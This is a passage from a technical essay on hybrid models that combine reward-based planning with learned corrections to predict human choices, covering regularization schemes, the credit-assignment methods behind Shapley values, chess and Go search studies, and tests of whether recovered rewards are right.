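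With choice data, unlike in the physical problem, adding the same constant to every correction in a state changes a penalty on their size but not the predictions. Some modelers remove this freedom by setting one option's correction to zero. If they do this for the fast route and penalize the other two corrections, the smallest correction gives w = 0.171. Doing it for the slow route gives 0.187. Penalizing all three corrections treats the routes alike, and the fitted corrections then sum to zero.

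None of these values is close to 0.30, the commuters' actual dislike of travel time in this example. Their habit favors slower routes, by an average of 0.12 per minute of travel. This has the same effect on their choices as a weaker dislike of time, so fitting with the size penalty gives w = 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. The true correction's squared size is about 28 times that of the smallest one. If the fast route slows to 20 minutes, the penalized model predicts that 20% of commuters will still take it, but only 7% will.

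The method therefore assumes that whatever the reward omits does not overlap with the features it includes, and it requires a penalty on the network's output. Neither a penalty on the network's internal weights nor a small multiplier, such as the δ in Wang and colleagues' model, guarantees that the reward keeps its meaning.

*Latent State Space Extension for Interpretable Hybrid Mechanistic Models* (2023) suggests a way to set the strength of the penalty. The modeler generates noisy data from the simple model alone, fits the hybrid to it, and raises the penalty until the learned part is negligible. If the learned part is larger when the hybrid is then fitted to real data, this indicates that the simple model is missing something. The paper tests this on simulated bacteria, using a growth model that leaves out acetate, a by-product that slows growth. The learned part lets the growth model's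 parameters change over time. The parameters stayed nearly constant when there was little acetate, but those related to its effects began to change as it accumulated.

We could do the same for travel by simulating commuters who care only about minutes. That would protect against fitting noise, but the simulated commuters have no habit, so we couldn't use them to see how the model would divide a habit between w and f.

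### Penalizing overlap with the reward's features

The argument for a size penalty breaks down if the modeler also penalizes the weights in w, which is common when there are many possible features and only a few should matter. Richter and Kilbertus demonstrate this with a target equal to φ₁ + φ₂, where the two features have unit size and no overlap. Both are available to the simple model, so the right answer is a weight of 1 on each and a network that does nothing. They add a penalty of μ(|w₁| + |w₂|), which pushes unneeded weights to zero, and the solution becomes

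w₁ = w₂ = 1 − μ(1 + λ₂)/(2λ₂) and f = (μ/(2λ₂))(φ₁ + φ₂)

With λ₂ = 1 and μ = 0.4, both weights shrink to 0.6 and the network relearns 0.2 of each feature, leaving 0.2 unexplained. The size penalty keeps the network's contribution small, but the simple model could have represented all of it.

OrthoReg replaces the size penalty with a penalty on overlap:

ρ Σⱼ ⟨f, φⱼ⟩²

Here ⟨f, φⱼ⟩ is the average product of the network's output and feature j over the data, and ρ is the strength of the penalty. In the same example, the network learns 0.2/ρ of each feature, and the weights are 0.8 − 0.2/ρ. With ρ = 1, nothing changes. With ρ = 100, the network's part falls to 0.002 and the weights rise to 0.798. A size penalty that strong would also suppress everything useful in the network, whereas the overlap penalty doesn't penalize the rest of f. The penalty on w still keeps the weights below 1. Refitting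 the selected features without it would correct this.

Richter and Kilbertus tested the method on simulated physical systems. One was a pendulum subject to three forces that the list of candidate terms couldn't represent. They scored the fitted equations from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that an equation contained exactly the right terms. OrthoReg scored 0.93, compared with 0.61 for the size penalty and 0.43 for equations without a network. In a stress test outside the training conditions, its squared error in predicting the rate of change was about 400 times lower than with the size penalty. Under the training conditions, however, its squared error in predicting the pendulum's path was about 12 times higher. On another system, an oscillator with two resting positions, OrthoReg's equations scored only slightly higher (0.63 compared with 0.59).

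So a modeler who chose the method that predicted best under familiar conditions could reject the one that recovered the equation better. Richter and Kilbertus also found smaller gains when the data were very noisy or when the missing forces were closely related to the candidate terms. The commuters' habit is a closely related missing term, and with a strong overlap penalty and an exact fit to the shares, w is again 0.179.

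To use this penalty with choices, the modeler has to subtract the mean from both f and the features within each state before measuring overlap. Otherwise, the network can avoid the penalty by shifting all the corrections in a state by the same amount, which doesn't change any prediction. For example, suppose the corrections for travel times of 10, 15 and 20 minutes are −0.6, 0 and 0.6. They rise by 0.12 per minute, which cancels part of the reward's penalty on travel time. Their overlap with the travel times is positive, but subtracting 0.133 from all three corrections makes it zero.

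The second change matters when one decision leads to another. If the correction f is applied after planning, it competes with the action values Q, rather than the immediate rewards, as an explanation of behavior. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, changing one weight changes Q in proportion to the total amount of that feature the planner expects from then on. The modeler should therefore measure the overlap between f and these expected totals. For example, a correction at a motorway entrance could have no overlap with the length of the entrance ramp but a large overlap with the length of the trip that follows.

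### Giving the two parts different inputs

L-MNL, the hybrid model of travel choice that uses separate inputs, prevents overlap by design. Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2020), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, write the score of an option as

w·x + f(z)

where x contains the variables whose weights the modeler wants to interpret and z contains all the others. Since f doesn't depend on x, changing a variable in x affects the score only through its weight.

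They tested this with simulated choices between two options. Each option's score was −p + 0.5a + 0.5b + qc, and they assumed the modeler didn't know that q and c mattered only through their product. The L-MNL network received q and c, while a second hybrid gave all five variables to both of its parts. Each of 100 repetitions used 1,000 choices for fitting and 200 for testing.

| Model | Held-out loss | Error in weight on p | Error in weight on a | Error in their ratio |
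|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formula | 0.47 nats | 6% | 14% | 11% |
| Linear in all five variables | 0.62 nats | 27% | 27% | 16% |
| Hybrid, shared inputs | 0.54 nats | 60% | 74% | 460% |
| Hybrid, separate inputs | 0.49 nats | 7% | 15% | 11% |

The hybrid with shared inputs predicted better than the linear model, but its weights were much less accurate because its network had learned part of the effects of p and a. With separate inputs, the weights were almost as accurate as with the correct formula. This is strong evidence that separate inputs can work for choices as well as for physical measurements. However, the simulation satisfied the method's assumptions, because the variables in the two parts were unrelated and the effects of p, a and b were linear.

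Sifringer and colleagues tested related inputs by making one of the network's variables increasingly correlated with p. Up to a correlation of about 0.4, the method did almost as well as the correct formula. It still beat the linear models up to 0.8, but not beyond that. If the network's inputs predict p, the network can learn the effect of p even though p isn't one of them.

This may have affected their study of real travelers, which used survey answers about traveling by car, train or Swissmetro, a proposed underground railway in Switzerland. Their preferred model gave only time, cost and frequency to the interpretable part. On 1,802 held-out answers, it reduced the loss from 0.80 to 0.61 nats. The ratio of the time and cost weights, which is the price travelers put on a minute, fell from 1.93 to 1.06 Swiss francs (the paper prints the inverse ratio). But one of the network's inputs was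 whether the traveler had an annual rail pass, which had a correlation of 0.90 with travel cost, above the level at which the method had trouble in the simulations. Nobody knows the true price of a minute for these travelers, so the better predictions don't show that 1.06 is more accurate.

In the route example, every w still fits equally well if the reward depends only on travel time and the correction only on the route's name, because each route has only one travel time. If travel times varied from day to day while the habit stayed the same, the daily changes in each route's share would determine w. The correction then could not depend on anything else that varies with the day's traffic, such as the weather.

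### Fitting the reward first

Wang and colleagues prefer to fit the reward first and then freeze it. This rules out the strange sign changes that joint training produced in ResLogit, but it also leaves in place any error caused by omitting habit from the reward fit.

Sifringer and colleagues measured the cost of this in another simulation, in which the true weights on p and a were −2 and 1.

| Order of fitting | Weight on p | Weight on a |
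|---|---|---|
| Reward, then network | −1.41 | 0.75 |
| Network, then reward | −1.59 | 0.82 |
| Both together | −1.95 | 1.00 |

Fitting the reward first made both weights too small, but their ratio was −1.88, close to the true value of −2. The missing product of q and c was unrelated to p and a, so leaving it out had a similar effect to making the choices more random. More randomness, like a low β, shrinks every weight in about the same proportion. The modeler could probably correct most of this shrinkage by freezing only the ratios and refitting β together with f. In a linear physical model fitted by squared error, leaving out an unrelated term wouldn't shrink the weights.

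If the missing part is related to the features, however, the ratios are also wrong, and refitting β can't correct them. For our commuters, w stays at 0.167, and the model predicts that 22% will keep taking the fast route after it slows to 20 minutes, slightly worse than the forecast from the smallest correction.

### Looking for flat minima

A size or overlap penalty is easy to define when the model adds its two parts together. Many scientific hybrids pass the output of an equation through a neural network instead, so there is no separate f to measure. Takeishi designed his method for both cases. It assumes that a wrong scientific parameter needs a finely tuned network to compensate for it, so that small changes to the network would spoil the fit. With the right parameter, the network's job should be simpler and the fit less sensitive to such changes. The method therefore minimizes the worst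 loss near the current network:

min over w and θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ r of L(w, θ + ε)

Here L is the prediction loss, θ is the network's internal weights, ε is a small change to them, and r is the largest change allowed. At each step, the program moves θ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original w and θ. It doesn't move w before calculating the slope, because a loss that is flat in w would mean the data barely constrain w.

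Takeishi compared this with a penalty on the network's weights and a penalty on its output. These are the errors in the scientific parameters, averaged over five runs.

| System | Penalty on weights | Penalty on output | Flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.0026 | 0.0004 | 0.0040 |
| Chemical reaction with diffusion | 0.00007 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.013 |
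| Wind tunnel | 0.695 | 0.044 | 0.022 |

The first three systems were simulations with an additive network. The wind tunnel data came from a real device, and there the network transformed the equation's output, so the output penalty applied to the difference between the full model and a version without the network. The true parameter for the wind tunnel was unknown, so Takeishi used a published value for comparison.

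Searching for flat minima did much better on the last two systems and worse on the first two. Even on the first two, it improved on training with no special penalty, which gave an error of 0.0199 for the pendulum. The output penalty gave the most accurate parameter for the pendulum, but about five times the prediction error of the other methods. Takeishi suggests that when a penalty improves the parameter but worsens predictions, the modeler can hold the parameter fixed and train the network again.

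These experiments all used physical systems and squared error, and the method's assumption can fail completely for choices. Suppose each of the three routes has its own correction. The effect of a small change in the corrections then depends only on the predicted shares, which are the same for every w. All the solutions are therefore equally flat, and the method gives no basis for choosing 0.30 over 0.167 or even over −0.15. If a neural network produces the corrections, the solutions can differ in flatness, but how they differ depends on which patterns that network represents easily. A habit that rises steadily with travel time might be easy for one network to represent and hard for another.

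### Training the prior on other people, tasks or goals

The methods so far use the same choices to estimate both habit and reward. When the two vary together, most of them attribute to the reward any behavior that either could explain, and no penalty setting can correct that for the commuters. A modeler with other data can estimate the habit separately. In a hybrid with a behavioral prior, this means training π0 on behavior that doesn't reflect the reward in Q.

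Suppose weekend drivers have the same habits as the commuters but don't care how long the trip takes. If habit is worth 0, 0.81 and 1.21 on the three routes, they would choose them 15%, 34% and 51% of the time. Dividing the commuters' shares by these percentages leaves the reward's contribution, which falls by a factor of 4.5 for every five extra minutes. With λ = 1, the best fit is w = 0.30, the correct value, and the forecast for the slower road is correct too.

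The result depends on the two groups having the same habits and on the weekend drivers being indifferent to travel time. If the weekend drivers dislike travel time at 0.10 per minute, the estimate for the commuters is only 0.20, because this comparison measures the difference between the groups. The estimate also falls if the weekend drivers avoid the slow route only because they don't know it. Commuters may also have formed their habits by trying to get to work quickly, and people who never had that goal would then have different habits.

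Training on the same people across many tasks avoids some of these differences. For example, a driving prior trained on trips to thousands of places, without the destination as an input, can learn that people prefer familiar roads or avoid difficult turns, but not where a particular driver wants to go, so the reward still has to explain that. But nearly everyone on those trips also wanted to save time and avoid a crash, and the prior will include the effects of both goals. The prior is therefore better suited to inferring a driver's destination than to inferring how much the driver values time.

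Keeping the prior simple might prevent it from learning some goal-directed behavior. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a model with a habit-like default policy that learns from the action probabilities of a more flexible controller. A limit on the default policy's complexity restricts which habits it can learn and how quickly. But simplicity doesn't reliably distinguish habits from goal-directed behavior. For example, "take the fastest route" is a very simple rule, and if the prior learned it, there would be almost nothing left for the reward to explain.

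## Dividing the predictive gain between the two parts

To measure how much of a hybrid's predictive success comes from the reward and planner, and how much from the part learned directly from behavior, the modeler needs four models. These are a model that assigns equal probability to every available action, the planner alone, the learned part alone, and the full hybrid. The modeler fits each one separately and scores them all on the same held-out decisions. Suppose the losses are as follows.

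| Model | Held-out loss |
|---|---|
| Even guessing | 2.0 nats |
| Planner alone | 1.5 nats |
| Learned part alone | 1.1 nats |
| Hybrid | 1.0 nats |

### Credit depends on the order

The hybrid's loss is 1.0 nats lower than the loss from guessing. If we add the planner first, it lowers the loss by 0.5 nats, and the learned part then lowers it by another 0.5. If we add the learned part first, it lowers the loss by 0.9 nats, and the planner then lowers it by only 0.1. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) similarly notes that replacing the inputs in any order accounts for the whole difference between two forecasts, but the order can greatly change the credit each input receives.

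The order in which we add the two parts matters because their predictions overlap. A planner predicts that drivers will avoid a slow road, and so does an imitation policy trained on drivers who avoided it. We credit that prediction to whichever part we add first. In the example, 0.1 nats of the gain can come only from the planner, 0.5 only from the learned part, and 0.4 from either.

The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging the gain each part adds over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. Here it assigns (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 nats to the planner and (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 nats to the learned part. With two parts, this is the same as assigning each part the gain that only it provides, plus half of the overlap.

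Each part can also make the other more useful. If the loss were 2.0 nats with neither part, 1.9 with the planner alone, 1.5 with the learned part alone and 1.0 with both, the planner would lower the loss by only 0.1 nats when added first but by 0.5 when added second. This could happen if the planner's scores were useful only among the few actions that people seriously consider, and the learned part identified those actions. A part's marginal gain can also be negative, as in the Minecraft study, where adding search to the imitation policy raised the loss by 0.09 nats in solo sessions.

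### What each figure answers

The planner's gain of 0.5 nats over guessing matters to someone who has a reward but no records of behavior to learn from. The gain of 0.1 nats is more useful to someone who already has a good imitation policy and is deciding whether a planner would improve its forecasts under similar conditions. The learned part's gain of 0.5 nats over the planner shows how much predictable behavior the planner misses.

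It's harder to think of a decision that depends on the Shapley value of 0.3. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) raise this objection in *Feature Importance*, where they discuss choosing between statistical variables. They argue that the rise in prediction error after dropping a variable has a clear meaning, while a Shapley value has none. They also object that the Shapley value can require fitting thousands of models, but a hybrid with two parts needs only four. The Shapley value can be a fair summary when there is no reason to prefer one order of adding the parts, as long as the modeler also reports the four losses behind it.

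Some of these figures depend on the baseline. Suppose the modeler replaces uniform guessing with a baseline that assigns each action a probability equal to its overall frequency, and that this baseline has a loss of 1.7 nats. The planner's gain when added first falls from 0.5 to 0.2 nats, and its Shapley value falls from 0.3 to 0.15, but its gain when added last is still 0.1.

None of these figures measures how much of the behavior is caused by reward. Verdinelli and Wasserman describe variables that always equal each other, though only some of them affect the outcome. With two such variables, dropping either one does not worsen the predictions, so the one that affects the outcome appears useless. The Shapley value splits the credit equally between them, even though one has no effect.

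The same thing happens in the three-route commuter example. The loss is 1.099 nats for guessing, 0.901 for the travel-time reward alone, 0.898 for a learned part with a separate score for each route, and 0.898 for the hybrid. The reward's gain is 0.198 nats when added first and zero when added last, so its Shapley value is 0.099. As we saw, commuters who strongly dislike long trips can make the same choices as commuters who don't mind them, so these figures would be the same for both.

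Reward's share of the predictive gain can be much smaller than its role in producing the choices. In Xie's simulations, reward drove every choice apart from random errors, but adding the rewards to a model that already used past choices lowered its loss by only 0.083 nats, about 8% of the total gain over guessing.

### Making the comparison fair

To measure how much one part improves prediction, the modeler has to remove it and refit the other. Without refitting, the result depends on how the original fit happened to divide the behavior between the parts. In the route example, a hybrid with a penalty of w = 0.15 per minute and one with w = 0.30 make identical predictions, and both have a loss of 0.898 nats. Setting the correction to zero without refitting raises the loss to 0.903 in one hybrid and 0.991 in the other, so the correction appears to contribute either 0.005 or 0.093 nats. Refitting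 the reward alone gives a loss of 0.901, so the correction's gain is 0.003 nats in both cases. We can therefore measure marginal gains in prediction even when the data can't identify the reward.

Each model also needs the same training data, the same amount of tuning, and enough capacity to learn from its inputs. If the learned part alone reached 1.15 nats instead of 1.10 because of poor training, the planner's gain when added last would appear to be 0.15 instead of 0.10. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves more generally that errors in these estimates depend on how well the reduced models are fitted. For neural networks, a simple control is to keep the architecture and training schedule unchanged and replace the planner's scores with zeros.

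Training also depends on a random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Giving both models the same seed removes some irrelevant differences, but adding the planner's scores still changes the course of training. The modeler should train both models with each of several seeds and report how much the gain varies.

To estimate how uncertain the predictive gain is for new people, the modeler should resample whole people instead of single decisions. This means calculating the difference in loss for each decision, then repeatedly drawing people at random with replacement and averaging the differences over all their decisions. The spread of the averages shows how much the gain depends on who was in the study. If each person made 200 choices and the differences in loss for one person's choices have a correlation of 0.05, the correct standard error is 3.3 times as large as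 the one calculated by treating all the choices as independent.

### A stronger reward-only model

The reward-only model also needs to be good. If the planner is added first, a weak reward-only model makes the planner's gain look too small and the learned part's gain look too large. The usual Boltzmann policy is often weak because it treats each choice as independent of the person's earlier choices, given the current situation. If a person keeps walking to work by a slower route, the model keeps predicting the faster one.

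Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, address this by applying the Boltzmann rule to whole policies instead of single actions:

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. Before it has data on a person's actions, the model assigns higher probability to policies with higher expected reward. It then uses Bayes' rule to shift probability toward policies that fit the person's actions.

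For example, suppose each person takes either route A on 90% of days or the slightly faster route B on 90% of days, and the reward makes the second policy three times as likely as the first. The model initially gives route A a probability of 30%. If the person takes A on the first day, the odds shift by a factor of nine in favor of the first policy, and the predicted probability of A rises to 70%. After four days on route A, it is about 90%. An ordinary Boltzmann policy that started at 30% would stay at 30%.

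Realistic tasks have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan instead train a network that takes the current state and a vector of random numbers, so that each vector produces a different policy. They reward the policies for doing well and for differing from one another. They then simulate thousands of games with these policies and train a second network to predict the next action from everything the simulated player has done so far.

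The Boltzmann Policy Distribution was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked together in three kitchens. Neither the ordinary Boltzmann policy nor an agent trained to play the game well predicted people's actions better than random guessing. The Boltzmann Policy Distribution predicted them nearly as well as behavior cloning trained on other people's games, even though the only human data it used were the earlier actions of the person it was predicting, in games that lasted less than three minutes.

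The reward would seem to contribute nothing on its own under the ordinary Boltzmann policy, but under the stronger model it contributes almost as much as the imitation policy. Part of that improvement comes from the person's earlier actions, which the stronger model uses and the Boltzmann policy does not. To divide the credit fairly, the modeler should give the learned part the same history.

### Adding engine search to a model of human chess

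MATILDA, a chess model that Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, describes, provides a detailed example of a paired comparison. It starts with Maia-3, a network trained to predict human moves from the position, the recent moves and the players' ratings. Carlson keeps Maia-3's weights fixed and takes its 16 most likely moves. The chess engine Stockfish searches ahead and scores each of these moves, and a small network uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's predictions:

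π(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(δ(a))

Here π0 is Maia-3's prediction and δ(a) is the adjustment. In the anchored planners described earlier, the adjustment was Q(a)/λ. MATILDA's network can learn a more complicated relationship, such as adding a bonus to the engine's top move or weighting the scores more heavily in some positions than others. The adjustments start at zero.

The data came from blitz and rapid games, two fast forms of chess, on the website Lichess. Many of the strongest accounts there belong to computers or cheaters, and an engine's scores would help predict another engine's moves. Carlson therefore excluded from both training and testing 2,892 accounts that Lichess had labeled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules. Before the exclusion, such accounts made up 12% to 42% of the samples at ratings of 2800 to 2900, 59% to 77% at 2900 to 3000, and 76% to 98% above 3000.

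Carlson then trained two versions of the model, one with the engine's scores and one without, on the same games by players rated above 2800, using the same seed and schedule. The table shows how much the version without scores improved on Maia-3 and how much the scores added. A third version used Lc0, an engine that searches differently.

| Rating | Test decisions | Gain from data and architecture | Further gain from Stockfish | Further gain from Lc0 |
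|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 35,528 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 10,018 | 0.4% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 3,881 | 0.5% | 9.6% | 6.6% |

The percentages are reductions in loss. Maia-3's loss for these players is about 1.15 nats per move, so Stockfish's contribution ranges from roughly 0.03 nats in the lowest band to 0.11 in the highest. The similar results with Lc0 show that the gain doesn't depend on one particular engine. These figures measure the gain from adding search to Maia-3. We can't calculate a Shapley value from them, because that also requires knowing how well the engine's scores predict people's moves without Maia-3.

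The final version of MATILDA, trained on many more games, lowered the loss above 3000 by 21.9%, from 1.165 to 0.910 nats. Carlson warns against treating the paired models' results as shares of this larger gain, because those models were trained on a smaller scale. Some of the additional gain may come from the extra games by top players, or from the network learning to use the engine's scores better.

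For players rated below 2800, the final model improved on Maia-3 by about 0.5%. This is weak evidence that search matters less for these players, because Carlson ran the engine on their rapid games but not on their blitz games, which made up most of the data. Among players rated 2700 to 2800, the gain was 0.4% in blitz and 6.8% in rapid. But Maia-3 was trained only on blitz, so the larger gain may partly reflect its weakness in slower games.

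Carlson also examined where the engine's scores helped. The largest gain, 41%, came from 886 decisions in which Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake and the player chose the engine's top move instead. Carlson takes this as evidence that strong players calculate ahead and see the mistake. When Maia-3's top prediction was a mistake but the player didn't choose the engine's top move, adding the scores made the predictions 3.8% worse. This group includes players who made the mistake Maia-3 predicted.

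These two figures exaggerate the contrast because they group decisions by what the player did. Any model that shifts probability toward the engine's favorite move will predict better when people play that move and worse when they don't. A fairer comparison groups positions by something known before the move. Combining Carlson's figures this way shows that positions where Maia-3's favorite was a mistake made up about 5% of decisions and supplied about 32% of the total gain. Engine search therefore helps much more in those positions, even after counting the cases where it made predictions worse.

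The paired test shows that the results of the engine's search predict expert moves, but it does not show that the experts themselves search. The engine's scores measure how good a move is, and strong players can find good moves without calculating. A grandmaster who recognizes the right move at a glance would produce the same predictive gain as one who works it out.

Carlson repeated the test in Go, using a network trained to imitate human players and a separate search program. Search barely changed the loss for two groups of strong amateurs (a rise of 0.12% and a fall of 0.04%), but lowered it by 1.8% for professionals in 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% for professionals in 2025. The 2014 and 2015 games predate the Go programs that surpassed professionals, so neither secret computer help nor training with such programs can explain the gain there. The online chess data, by contrast, may still include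 some undetected cheaters.

The Go experiment also shows why the control without search is necessary. For the lower-ranked amateurs, the full model had a 2.7% lower loss than the imitation network, but the version without search did just as well, so this gain is not evidence that search helped. The comparison between amateurs and professionals is less reliable because the searches differed. For amateurs, Carlson ran one short search per position, which scored only about a third of the candidate moves. For professionals, the program searched every candidate separately.

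Carlson calculated uncertainty by resampling whole players. This matters most above 3000, where the full test set had 36,650 decisions but only 105 players, and the ten most active made 39% of the decisions. The 95% interval for the final model's gain there was 17.8% to 26.1%. It doesn't include variation between training runs, because Carlson trained each model only once.

Players of these games are known to want to win, so the experiments are evidence that planning with a known reward helps predict behavior, but they don't test a reward inferred from behavior.

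### A stronger imitation policy leaves less for search

The gain from adding one part also depends on how good the other part already is. When Jacob and colleagues added search to Maia1900, an older imitation network, the share of human moves it matched rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. *Human-Aligned Chess With a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) added search to Allie, a larger network that also sees the earlier moves in the game, and the share rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%. The two studies used different players and positions, so we can't attribute the whole difference in gain to the networks.

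Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tested Maia-3 on the same 884,049 positions as Allie.

| Model | Parameters | Search | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | No | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | No | 57.1% |

Replacing Allie's network with the largest Maia-3 improved the match by 1.4 points, seven times as much as adding search. Maia-3 treats each square of the board as a separate input and uses an attention mechanism that adapts to how the pieces move. It was also trained on more recent games than Allie, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. But it shows that a model can reach 55.9% without search, even though search gave Allie its last 0.2 points.

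Maia-3's success is compatible with people planning, because a network trained on their moves also learns the results of their planning. It might even learn to look ahead internally. Monroe and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found evidence of this in another chess network.

The gain from search also depends on the players' strength. In Allie, search improved the match to human play only for players rated about 2300 or higher. MATILDA's gains are much larger, but they are for players above 2800, where Maia-3 is unreliable. Maia-3's training gave all players above 2600 together no more weight than a single 100-point rating band below that level. In one position that Carlson tested, raising the players' ratings to 3200 cut the probability of Maia-3's top move from 65% to 27%, a change that the training data couldn't justify. The version of MATILDA without search had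 extra data from strong players but could only adjust the fixed network's predictions. Training an imitation network from the start on more elite games might reduce the gain from search.

As in Jacob and colleagues' experiments, search changed playing strength far more than it changed prediction. Zhang and colleagues had versions of Allie play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie played at a level of 2136 without search and 2528 with a version of search that spent more effort where people would think longer. With a gap that large, the stronger player should score about 90% in a match between the two. A version with the same amount of search on every move played at only 2318, although both versions with search matched 55.9% of human moves.

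### Replacing one component at a time

A large gain from the learned part shows that the reward-based model is missing something, but not what. Modelers can narrow this down by finding the individual decisions that the learned model predicts much better. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes a version of this called scientific regret minimization, which uses the gap in performance on each decision to find where a theory needs improvement. The modeler still has to work out what those decisions have in common.

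Eckstein and colleagues were more systematic in their experiment with four options and drifting payoffs. They moved from a classic reward-learning model to an unrestricted network by relaxing one kind of assumption at a time. They trained every model on data from the same 690 people, and the scores below come from another 86. The losses are approximate conversions from the scores.

| Model | What can change a choice's value | Score | Loss |
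|---|---|---|---|
| Best classic model | Its latest payoff and old value, through a fixed formula | 60.6% | 0.501 nats |
| Flexible formulas | The same information, through any formula | 60.8% | 0.498 nats |
| Context | The values of all four options as well | 65.4% | 0.425 nats |
| Memory | The latest payoff and a learned summary of earlier payoffs | 68.3% | 0.381 nats |
| Unrestricted network | All past payoffs and choices, combined in any way | 68.3% | 0.381 nats |

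Eckstein and colleagues extended each hybrid's separate component for past choices in the same steps.

The unrestricted network's loss was 0.12 nats lower than the classic model's. That difference alone has many possible explanations, but the intermediate models rule out some of them. Making the formulas flexible lowered the loss by only 0.003 nats. Adding the other options' values lowered it by 0.073 nats. With these values, the model can treat a payoff of 50 points differently when the alternatives seem to be worth 10 than when they seem to be worth 90. Replacing those values with a memory of earlier events lowered the loss by another 0.043 nats.

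The memory model keeps payoffs and past choices separate, applies the same update to every option, and lets the values of options the person didn't choose fade at a fixed rate. The last step, to the unrestricted network, removed all of these restrictions but did not improve prediction.

The gain from each step still depends on the order in which the parts are added. Eckstein and colleagues attribute 0.073 nats to context because they added it before memory. The memory model predicts better than the context model, even though its reward component doesn't receive the other options' values. If they had added memory first, they would have attributed the gain from both steps to memory, and adding context afterward would not have measurably improved prediction. The results therefore don't show that people use context for three-fifths of the unexplained behavior and memory for the rest.

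Eckstein and colleagues simulated each model on the task to see which behaviors each change explained. When people chose the same option twice in a row, they were more likely to choose it again if its payoff had just risen. The classic model and the version with flexible formulas did the opposite. They kept running averages, so for a given latest payoff, a higher earlier payoff raised the option's estimated value. Adding context was enough to correct this, but the context model still switched too often. It repeated a choice for 5.5 trials on average, compared with 6.9 for people. The memory model averaged 7.5, which wasn't significantly different from people.

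These comparisons are better controlled than Carlson's in some ways. Eckstein and colleagues tested on new people, trained each model from five different starting points, and used a third group of people to choose the settings. Their significance tests treat 413 blocks of trials as independent, although the blocks came from only 86 people. But even if each person's blocks were identical, the standard errors would be only about 2.2 times larger than reported, and the differences of 0.073 and 0.043 nats would still be far too large to attribute to chance.

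Each model also used one set of parameters for everyone, which creates a harder problem. A network with memory can infer traits from a person's earlier choices, such as a tendency to switch often, and adjust its later predictions, but the classic model can't. Some of the gain credited to memory might therefore reflect differences between people instead of the way each person learns. Eckstein and colleagues ruled this out as the full explanation with further analyses, but they acknowledge that it may contribute. A classic model whose parameters adapt to each person during the task, much as the Boltzmann Policy Distribution adapts to each player, would be a stronger baseline for measuring what the extra memory adds.

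## Testing whether the learned part hides an error in the reward

A hybrid model can predict behavior perfectly even when its reward is wrong, so anyone who wants to interpret or reuse the reward has to test it separately. The five tests below are ordered from least to most effort. The first needs only simulated data, and the last needs evidence from outside the study. None can prove that a reward is right, but each can catch errors that don't show up in held-out loss.

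### Recovering a planted reward from simulated people

In the first test, the modeler simulates people with a known reward and a known habit, generating about as many choices as the real data contain. The modeler then fits the hybrid to these choices, using the same settings as for the real data, and compares the recovered reward with the known one.

The test uses simulated people because experimenters can't directly observe a real person's reward. Asking people what they want wouldn't fully solve this, because an experimenter who is wrong about people's biases could misread their reports as well as their behavior (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*).

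Suppose we simulate commuters with a penalty of 0.30 per minute of travel and a habit of taking the slower routes. A hybrid that only weakly penalizes the size of its learned part estimates the travel penalty at 0.18, so it fails the test. If the simulated habit is instead unrelated to travel time, the same hybrid estimates 0.30 and passes. The modeler should therefore test several habits, including some that closely follow the reward's features, and report the error for each.

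*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) ran this kind of test on simulated people moving through random mazes. In each maze, seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, and others had one of five biases, such as looking only a short way ahead or being overconfident that their moves would succeed. Each type also had a version that made random errors.

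Shah and colleagues scored a recovered reward by giving it to a perfect planner and measuring the true reward the planner earned, as a percentage of the maximum. This is often more useful than comparing the rewards number by number, because two rewards with different numbers can still lead to the same actions.

One method used an exact planner with fixed assumptions about how people choose. Its recovered reward earned 98% of the maximum when the simulated people planned perfectly, but only 9% when the same people made random errors. A modeler who simulated only perfect planners would have concluded that the method worked. Two methods that learned how the simulated people planned were more robust, averaging 86% and 90% across all 12 types of simulated people, compared with 72% for the exact planner. The method that averaged 90% had the advantage of learning how people planned from the true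 rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 mazes.

Chan and colleagues found that assuming a biased person makes only random errors can give a worse estimate of the reward than ignoring the person's behavior. But a model with the right type of bias could do better than one that assumed only random errors, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong. This fits evidence from Hong and colleagues that smaller errors in the human model tend to produce smaller errors in the estimated reward.

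If the fit gives the wrong answer in this test, the failure is serious because the modeler knows exactly how the simulated people behave. Passing is reassuring only to the extent that real people resemble the simulated ones. If real commuters have a habit that the modeler didn't think to simulate, the test can't detect the error it causes.

### Refitting to see whether the reward moves

In the second test, the modeler refits the hybrid to the real data with different random seeds, anchor strengths and penalties on the correction, then keeps every version whose held-out loss is within sampling error of the best. If these versions have clearly different rewards, the data haven't determined the reward. Changing the anchor strength changes the scale of the reward, so the modeler should compare forecasts or the ratios between weights instead of the raw weights.

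The commuter model fails this test if the correction is unrestricted, because penalties of 0.15 and 0.30 per minute fit equally well but give different forecasts. In the Tokyo route study, the sign of the weight on road speed depended on how strongly Ma and Seo penalized the correction, although the loss also changed.

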